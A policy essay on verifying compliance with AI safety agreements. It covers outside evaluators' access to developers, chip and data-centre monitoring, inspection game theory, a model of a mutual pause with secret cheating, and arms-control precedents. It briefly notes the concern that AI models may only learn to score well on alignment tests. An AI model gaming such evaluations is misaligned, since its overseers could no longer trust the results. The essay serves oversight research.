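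The internal version of the report contained examples missing from the public version, and these made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version would have been too optimistic. This is good evidence for giving evaluators private information, and sharing it required no special equipment or new science.

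In a much deeper review, a second METR team of four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing staff and studying data on unreleased models, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that development was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. In a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

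Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, according to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the team found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His second reason is fair, because if the danger is that AI research speeds up too much, a public guide to speeding it up would make things worse.

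The October reviewers could therefore publish everything they saw, though it was little, while the November team saw a lot but could publish little of it. As evaluators get more access, the public has to rely more on their character. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this and now requires people in that position to step aside. It takes no money from AI companies but acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at them.

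IAEA inspectors also keep most of what they see confidential. But unlike METR, they work under a board that includes rivals of the countries they inspect, and those rivals can demand answers.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, doubts that anyone is ready to audit the risk of losing control of AI. She observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could prove or disprove. They report good scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Nuclear inspectors can subtract one number from another, whereas METR has to judge whether a long argument is convincing, and two honest evaluators could disagree about that.

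### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

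The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also wrote that they feared the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

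Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who passes on secrets carelessly, even to an evaluator. But whichever account is true, an employee who saw the dismissals would probably hesitate to volunteer information to METR. The remedy is a written rule, agreed before the evaluators arrive, on what staff may tell them. Five days after the dismissals were announced, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

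The right to hold private interviews doesn't guarantee that inspectors will get them. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists alone, but many of the scientists insisted on a witness or a tape recorder.

Rules may not be enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and has resigned. Robinson thinks the underlying problem is the companies' culture, not particular rules or laws. thezvi agrees that culture matters, and adds that people determined to game a rule will find a way.

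### Counting chips

Anthropic seems very unlikely to let a Chinese government evaluator work in its offices. Proposals for verification between states (checks that don't rely on trust) therefore focus on chips and the data centers that house them.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sort the measures in eight such proposals. They start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be monitored. Inspectors therefore have to keep new chips from escaping the system, find hidden existing chips, and make sure that monitored chips do only what the agreement allows. For each measure, Koopmanschap and Barten look for an "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold below which the measure stops working.

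New chips are the easiest to control, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. In one respect this is easier than accounting for plutonium. A plutonium shortfall may be material stuck in pipes, but if the register lists 10,000 chips and the inspector counts 9,990, ten are missing.

However, the register would have to start with millions of chips already sold. The research group Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, enough to fill 100 secret sites with 10,000 chips each.

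Chip tracking would miss chips made in a secret factory, though such a factory is thought to be too big and complex to build covertly in the next few years. Many of the necessary techniques already exist, but governments would have to make manufacturers and buyers report to a common register, and China would have to open its chip factories to inspectors.

### Finding data centres

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI, looking only for large sites, had located facilities holding 15% of the chips. Satellite images can be used to search for others without anyone's permission, and data centres are usually recognizable by their cooling equipment. The table uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its unit. The last column assumes that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed.

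| Size in H100s | Power | What shows from above | Training compute in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling plant on a scale that is hard to hide | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hotel or supermarket | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 10²⁴ FLOP |

Satellite detection becomes unreliable below around 10,000 chips. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that sorts satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but it could belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest site in the table.

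A hidden site of 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in about nine and a half months. If better algorithms later produce the same model with a tenth of the compute, 1,000 chips will be enough, and the satellites will probably miss them. Two of the eight proposals ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. Runs that large would probably need a site that inspectors can find. The strictest proposal bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, which the chips in a single container could perform, and would monitor groups of more than 16 H100s, which fit in a couple of servers.

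These limits apply only when nobody is trying to hide. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. But their figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better, especially with help from informants. Still, a secret data centre leaves inspectors less evidence than a secret enrichment plant, because it releases no uranium dust, only heat, which many other buildings also give off.

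### Checking what a cluster computes

At a site a state has declared, inspectors could watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras and measure power use and network traffic. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so the traffic may reveal a training run that the owner described as something else. Chips could also record their own activity, but older ones lack the necessary security features.

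A more direct method is to repeat part of the work. The developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals during training and keeps a record of the data used in between. An inspector picks some intervals at random, runs the training again from one saved copy, and checks that it leads to the next. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 100 of them. If the inspector repeats 20, the chance of catching at least one false interval is

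1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

and the check costs only 2% of the original computing. It doesn't detect training on chips that nobody declared, which is why the search for hidden sites matters so much. It also requires the weights and the training data, the very things that a developer most wants to keep from a foreign government, so the inspector would have to work inside a sealed facility that both sides trusted.

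Researchers have proposed all these methods, but none is ready for use between rivals. Koopmanschap and Barten nonetheless think monitoring declared sites is a solvable problem, because inspectors who can't tell what a cluster is doing can have it switched off and confirm that it stays off. That works for an agreement to stop certain training, but it is much less useful for a baseline standard, which lets companies keep training if they do it safely.

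They also don't address how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or the legal and commercial objections that could block an inspection even if the technology works.

### What outsiders can't see

A foreign government can learn something about compliance with the standards for chips and buildings without being invited to inspect them, but for most of the other standards it can see little until something has gone wrong.

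| Standard | What an outsider can check | What requires deep access |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on compute | Chip sales, large data centres | What the chips are computing |
| Capability tests | What a released model can do | How hard the testers tried, and what unreleased models can do |
| Training methods | Almost nothing | Training records, internal messages, interviews |
| Weight security | Very little | Network design, access lists, trial attacks |
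| Halt systems | Whether agents reach outside systems, if the victims report it | Logs, and a live trial of the switch |

An evaluator with deep access can check every item in the last column, but granting that access weakens security somewhat. METR (2026), for instance, disclosed that outsiders had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. In an agreement between rivals, each government would have to rely on evaluators working in the other country, under that country's laws.

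The United States and China could start by each letting the other's inspectors into an old data centre with nothing secret in it, to try to work out what the chips were doing. The Joint Verification Experiment similarly let American and Soviet scientists try out their methods before a treaty relied on them.

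## How a party weighs breaking a standard

A company or government will keep some standards even if nobody checks, such as protecting its own model weights and answering an incident channel, because it would gain nothing by quietly stopping. A party is tempted to cheat only on standards that require it to give up an advantage. For example, a company that waits 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, or a country that stays under a limit on training compute, falls behind rivals that don't.

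Many standards combine requirements that serve a company's own interests with requirements it would rather avoid. Multifactor login benefits a company more than it burdens it, but cutting researchers off from outside networks slows their work. A capability test is a small burden unless the result requires the company to stop. A company can therefore intend to follow most of a standard and still want to evade the one clause that would delay it by months. Inspectors should check that clause most closely.

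### When cheating pays

Game theorists have studied this choice since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on inspections. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger compares the fare with the fine multiplied by the chance of a check. If the fine is 20 times the fare and inspectors check one journey in 20, dodging the fare costs as much on average as buying a ticket.

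A state or company that has accepted a standard faces a similar choice. Let G be its net gain from a breach that nobody detects in time, C its net loss if somebody does, and p the probability of timely detection. Both G and C are measured against complying, which counts as zero. The average result of a breach is

(1 − p) × G − p × C

so breaking the standard pays when

p < G ÷ (G + C)

If G and C are both 10, p must reach 0.5 to deter a breach. If G is 90 and C is still 10, p must reach 0.9. Inspectors who catch six breaches in ten would deter a party in the first case but not in the second, even though the rule and the penalty are the same. Raising C to 90 in the second case would lower the required p to 0.5.

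Detection has to come early enough to be useful. The game-theory paper *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines the "critical time" as the longest delay before detection that still meets an agreement's objectives. If an inspector proves that a country trained a forbidden model only a year after the country began using it, the inspection adds nothing to p.

A party considering cheating also has to weigh its own chance of being caught, which may be lower than the average. Munich's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One reason, according to Avenhaus, was that habitual fare-dodgers learned to recognise them. A developer that knows which data centres inspectors visit can likewise lower its chance of being caught.

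False alarms make compliance less attractive. If an honest party has a probability α of facing a false accusation that costs it f, complying is no longer worth zero, and p must reach

(G + α × f) ÷ (G + C)

If a party would gain 10 from an undetected breach (G) and lose 10 from a detected one (C), the chance of detection must be at least 0.5 to deter it. That rises to 0.55 if a party that complies has a 25% chance of being falsely accused and losing 4. False accusations are a particular problem for AI, where inspectors often have to judge test scores and arguments. Inspectors could catch more breaches by raising the alarm on weaker evidence, but they would also accuse more honest developers.

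### What a written standard changes

If two governments sign a limit on training runs, signing does not by itself change the gain from a secret run above the limit (G), what satellites can detect, or the penalty for a violation. If the other side then complies, G may even grow, because being the only country above the limit is worth more than being one of two.

A norm can still change the calculation through reputation. If other governments know that one has cheated, they will be less willing to sign the next agreement with it, which adds to C. A written definition helps because, without one, other governments may not agree that a large secret training run was wrong. But reputation deters only a party that expects to need the others later, and a government that thinks a lead in AI will decide the whole contest between them may not expect to.

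Domestic law gives individuals reasons of their own to comply. An executive who could go to prison has a large C, even if the company stands to gain billions. Engineers who know an order is illegal are more likely to refuse or report it, which raises p.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thinks companies already have enough legal reason to be careful. He told them they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. That liability gives companies a real incentive to avoid attacks but a weak one to respect a limit on training, because a company that exceeds the limit and harms nobody has no victim to compensate. Domestic law is also a weak deterrent when the government itself wants the breach, because the government controls the prosecutors.

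### A model of a pause with a secret cheat

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long an agreement between two countries could last if they pause all work on making AI more capable but continue their safety research (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026). Such a pause goes well beyond most baseline standards, so the model is most relevant to standards that limit compute or require a developer to stop.

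One country starts six months ahead. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it takes longer than six months to draw level. In the simplest version of the model,

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If diffusion is four times as fast as own research and closes 13.4% of the gap a month, the follower needs 12 months. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up over time, also starts from 12 months.

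During the pause, either country may secretly resume development. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the race resumes. If it finds out too late, the country that cheated keeps its advantage. The response window is the time the other country has to respond. When the follower cheats, the window is the time it needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. Gan's main example sets the leader's restart time at zero and simply assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond to a breach by the leader.

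Gan then values survival at 1 for each country and full control over what AI makes possible at another 4, and assumes that a catastrophe destroys both.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Share of control | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | Half | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond | 20% | All | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | Half | 0.8 | 1.0 |
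| It waits while the other advances | 20% | None | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The first value, for example, is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Each country prefers a joint pause to a race, but most wants to advance while the other pauses.

In the compliance condition, G is 3.2 − 2.5, or 0.7, and C is 2.5 − 1.0, or 1.5, because the punishment for cheating is a return to the race. The probability of timely detection must therefore be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. The threat to restart the race is believable because racing is worth 1.0 to the victim and waiting is worth only 0.6.

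### Why the agreement runs out of time

In Gan's model, monitoring turns up evidence of a secret programme at random moments. If findings arrive at an average rate of m a month and the response window is w months, the chance of a finding within the window is

1 − e^(−m × w)

To reach 32% in 12 months, m has to be about 0.032, a surprisingly lax rate that means waiting an average of 31 months for a finding. A shorter window requires a higher rate, and both countries have to pay for it. Neither will pay more than 1.5, which is what it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the price Gan assumes, that buys a rate of at most 0.056, which deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months. In general, the monitoring needed to deter a breach must cost no more than either country gains from the agreement.

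The window shrinks throughout the pause because compute keeps growing, doubling every six months in the main example. A follower that starts cheating in month 18 has the same models as one that starts on the first day, but far more chips, so it catches up sooner.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring rate needed | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
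| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9. After that, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. The gap between the two countries' models is still the same as at the start, so comparing the models would not reveal the problem.

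Some changes to the terms make the agreement last longer. If the follower also has to match the leader's safety research, Gan estimates that the chance of catastrophe while both cooperate could fall from 10% to 6.8%. This makes cooperation more valuable, so it can be sustained until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. That is the limit in the model because the planned pause lasts 36 months, and a follower that started cheating any later would not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

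The agreement is fragile in other ways. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules it out from the first day. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the assumed price.

Export controls and better security could therefore support an agreement by lengthening the response window. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving diffusion raises it to 14.9. The follower would be unlikely to welcome either measure as part of the agreement.

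### How far to trust the dates

All these dates depend on illustrative inputs. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and calls the results conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The dates are also very sensitive to the assumed risks. The main example uses much lower risks than the scenario on which Gan bases the rest of the model, in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. With that scenario's risks, cooperation is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead, the agreement lasts about three days.

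The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates. It holds in every variation Gan tried that started with a window, and it depends only on compute continuing to grow. An agreement that also limited new data centres could slow the shrinking. Gan doesn't model that choice, but finds that if compute doubles every three months instead of six, the window ends at month 10.9.

Deterring cheating is also a weaker goal than keeping it from succeeding. When p is 32%, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. To keep that chance below 10% at the start of the pause, a government would need a monitoring rate of about 0.19, more than three times what both countries would pay for. I expect most defence ministries would ask for a rate closer to 0.19.

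The model also treats being overtaken as a strategic loss in itself. Under Gan's numbers, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower is tempted to cheat only if a temporary lead is useful, for instance to attack the other country's computers before it recovers. Even when cooperation is sustainable, two countries will still race if each expects the other to.

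### When inspection is itself a threat

Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that those secrets are the main obstacle to arms control. An inspected state has to be open enough for others to detect cheating, but not so open that they learn how to defeat the state. Sometimes no level of openness achieves both. They show that without this conflict, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could open up until the probability of detecting cheating, p, was high enough.

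Coe and Vaynman test their argument on three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. They attribute this to Iraq's belief that the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its forbidden programmes by 1996, but the obstruction made it look guilty. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The limits that worked best covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

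These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is clearly important. It is harder to tell how often the problem was decisive, because a government that simply wants to keep its weapons can also blame the inspectors.

The conflict is more severe when a state can easily disguise the forbidden activity and when other secrets are nearby. Coe and Vaynman contrast producing bomb material, which needs large plants, with assembling a bomb, which could take place at many military bases and look like ordinary explosives testing. Limits on chips and data centres resemble limits on producing bomb material, while limits on how a developer trains a model are closer to limits on assembly, and the same building may also hold the weights, unpublished methods and military work. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states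 are reluctant to limit a technology with valuable civilian uses.

A small loss of secrecy could end Gan's agreement. At month 12, cooperating is worth only 0.3 more than racing once a country has paid for monitoring. If inspections also exposed secrets worth 0.3 to that country, the agreement would end about seven months early.

### How leaders describe the prize

G depends on how much a leader believes AI is worth, and the leaders of both countries describe it as a great prize. On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Taken literally, this means second place is worth nothing, so almost any delay would look too risky. Two weeks later he put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and rejected deeper cooperation. "When you're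 leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. This resembles the reasoning Coe and Vaynman describe.

Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China must "win superiority in the field of AI" (Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, 2025). In January 2026 he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" (Tom's Hardware, *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech*, 2026). The five-year plan that followed in March made technological dominance a core goal of national security, according to Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026). It also promised "extraordinary measures" to make China a global leader in AI and other fields (MIT FutureTech, *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI*, 2026).

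Xi speaks differently to foreign audiences. Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) reports that in July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". A country in second place has good reason to say this, regardless of what it would do if it were ahead.

Public statements are poor evidence of what a leader privately thinks a breach would be worth. Trump was arguing against regulation, and Xi was urging on his own officials. But rivals hear these statements too. An American negotiator who reads that China means to win superiority will assume a high Chinese G and demand more intrusive inspections, whatever Xi intended.

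The heads of the leading American companies have been more willing to slow down. Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed Amodei's call, though they compete with him. Sacks replied that a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. It could, but Gan's table shows why it might not. Pausing together is worth 2.5, while pausing alone as the other side advances is worth 0.6. A company can want a joint slowdown but refuse to go first, and it can still be tempted to cheat once the slowdown begins.

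### Whether fear makes cheating unattractive

Countries might show more restraint because a secret advance could also destroy the country that makes it. In Gan's main example, a country that advances alone runs a 20% risk of catastrophe. If its government put that risk at 34%, cheating would be worth 0.66 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.5, the same as cooperating, so G would be zero.

Doubt about the value of controlling AI has the same effect. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that control will be worth nothing. The expected value of control falls from 4 to 2, and pausing and cheating are then both worth 1.6. The country would keep to a limit on training out of self-interest, so inspections would have no cheating to deter.

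Fear might justify restraint even without an agreement. In Gan's simulations, a race at full speed ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, compared with 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research. Both figures are for a case where the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. In both cases, the pause uses up the leader's whole lead.

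There is some sign of this fear in Beijing. At the same Politburo session where he spoke of superiority, Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" (Xinhua). There is less sign of it in Washington. Trump called the companies' warnings "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world, according to The Straits Times.

G also depends on what a leader fears. Trump has said that winning would help to address the risks of AI. Someone who believes that is mainly afraid of the rival's AI, and the more dangerous AI seems, the more they stand to gain from developing it first. Fear lowers G only if each government is afraid of its own programme.

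Too much fear of a race can also undermine the threat to restart it. If a race would probably end in catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating may prefer to stay paused, as happens in the first six months of Gan's high-risk version. The cheat then loses nothing by being caught, so C is zero and no amount of monitoring deters it. The agreement becomes possible only once safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable.

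## Broken commitments in arms control and in AI

Governments that sign arms agreements make the same calculation, and some have cheated. In each of these five cases, a state broke an agreement or suspended its participation.

| Case | What the state promised | Advantage sought | How others found out | How long that took | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Not to develop or make them | A weapon its rivals had given up | A suspicious outbreak in 1979, then a defector in 1989 | 14 years after the ban took effect | An admission in 1992 and a few years of site visits |
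| Iraq before 1991 | Not to make nuclear weapons, and to declare its nuclear material | A bomb | Inspections imposed after a lost war | About nine years | Forced dismantling, and stricter inspection rules for others |
| North Korea | The same as Iraq | A bomb, to deter attack | Chemical analysis of samples in 1992 | One to three years | An aid deal, withdrawal in 2003 and a nuclear test in 2006 |
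| Russia and intermediate-range missiles | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles that neighbours such as China already had | US intelligence on flight tests | About six years until the public accusation | American withdrawal in 2019 |
| Russia and New START | At most 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, with inspections | Pressure on the United States over Ukraine | Russia announced the suspension | No time at all | The United States stopped sharing data too, and the treaty expired in 2026 |

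### Secret programmes

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. It employed tens of thousands of people and worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons.

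In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. The US government suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention but had no proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had run an institute in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. The programme had been easy to hide because vaccine and weapons factories use much of the same equipment. A forbidden AI training run would be hard to spot for a similar reason, since it can use the same chips and data centres as a permitted one, and an employee may again be the person who exposes it.

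Iraq had inspectors, but they checked only what it declared. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began secretly enriching uranium, partly with calutrons, electromagnetic machines that the Manhattan Project had used and later programmes had abandoned. Western intelligence agencies weren't looking for such an old method. In June 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors photographed lorries carrying calutron parts out of a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. An AI inspectorate that watched only for the most efficient way to train a model could similarly miss a developer using a less efficient one.

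Inspectors in North Korea found evidence that the country had understated how often it separated plutonium. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992, when it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors took samples at the plant and measured how much of the plutonium had decayed into americium, which happens at a known rate. The results pointed to separation in three different years. Inspectors could not date the training of an AI model this way, because nothing in its weights decays at a known rate.

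Early detection did not stop North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. North Korea threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, and the next year the United States promised it two power reactors and regular fuel oil in return for a freeze on plutonium production. The freeze lasted until 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the treaty. The United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), but North Korea tested a bomb anyway. By then its neighbours and the United States had known about the plutonium for 14 years, but they had no response they were willing to risk, since North Korean artillery could hit Seoul.

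### Two missile treaties that worked for years

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles. By mid-1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846, with each country's inspectors monitoring the other. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001.

According to the US government, Russia began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, around 2008. The INF Treaty allowed a state to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. Russia fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked permissible, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range. A developer could similarly evade a limit on training runs by splitting one large run into stages and counting each separately.

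In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied this and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned missiles. After five more years of argument, the United States left the treaty in August 2019, and 16 days later it tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia's main penalty was that the United States was no longer bound by limits Russia had already broken.

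New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, broke down publicly. The United States and Russia stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Vladimir Putin demanded an end to American support for Ukraine and wanted Britain and France to join arms control talks. He also promised to stay within the treaty's main limits.

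The American government could no longer check that promise properly. Its report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, found that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number". In September 2025, Russia offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government never replied, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

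Perry World House attributes the failure to extend New START mainly to the war in Ukraine and American doubts that the US arsenal was large enough given China's build-up. Days after the treaty expired, Russia reportedly agreed to keep to the limits as long as the United States did (Wolf 2026), but the Council on Foreign Relations judges that both countries seem ready to deploy more weapons. Still, Russia apparently stayed at or near the limit through 2024, more than four years after inspections stopped. It may have valued American restraint, or it may have had no pressing use for more warheads.

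### Do states keep their promises, or promise only what is easy?

These cases give too bleak a picture, because broken commitments get more attention than kept ones. About 186 members of the NPT have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA's board has formally found six of them, about 3%, in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Of the six, only North Korea has built a bomb. South Africa dismantled six bombs and then joined the treaty. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, in 2023.

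In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their treaty obligations most of the time. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and officials then follow the rules out of habit, because reconsidering every decision would take too much time and effort. When a state does fall short, it is usually because the wording is unclear, the state lacks money or skill, or the changes the treaty requires take longer than expected. Chayes and Chayes therefore preferred reporting, discussion and technical help to sanctions, which are expensive and which governments seldom impose.

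George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance was indeed high, but largely because most treaties require little of states. They called an agreement "deep" if it requires states to act very differently from how they would act without it.

Suppose ten countries each plan to have 100 missiles. If they sign a limit of 110, all ten comply and nothing changes. If they sign a limit of 40 and two of them cheat by keeping 100 each, compliance falls to 80%, but the agreement achieves far more because the total drops from 1,000 missiles to 520. Downs and his colleagues added that deeper limits give countries more to gain by cheating, so they also need stronger punishment.

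Chayes and Chayes's argument doesn't explain the Soviet biological programme well, since nobody runs a secret organisation of that size because a treaty is badly worded. It doesn't fit North Korea or Iraq well either. But the argument of Downs and his colleagues is hard to test, since it depends on what a state would have done without the treaty. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States in 1987, which looks like a deep concession, but Mikhail Gorbachev was looking for ways to cut military spending and might have scrapped some of them anyway.

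In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated how inclined each state was to join treaties of this kind, to avoid crediting the NPT with restraint that its members would have shown anyway. Even with this adjustment, members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Statistics can't fully capture a government's private intentions, but this is decent evidence that the treaty changed some decisions. On the whole, Chayes and Chayes seem right about ordinary obligations, and Downs and his colleagues about the few that forbid something a government badly wants.

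### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024 sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each of the sixteen promised to publish a policy on severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

By METR's count, twelve of the twenty companies, including ten of the original sixteen, had published a policy by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. IBM, Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu were among the eight that had not. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline.

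METR found that nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development, which is a harder promise. Cohere's policy did neither. So 60% of the signatories published a policy, and 40% explained in theirs when they would stop developing a model. Nobody had the power to penalise the companies that published nothing. Downs and his colleagues would predict this pattern, though some companies without a policy may have thought that their models were too weak to need one.

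### Permission to follow a rival down

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced a clause that allows the company to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger to everyone and limit how much its own precautions could achieve. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor did and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer" (OpenAI). Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

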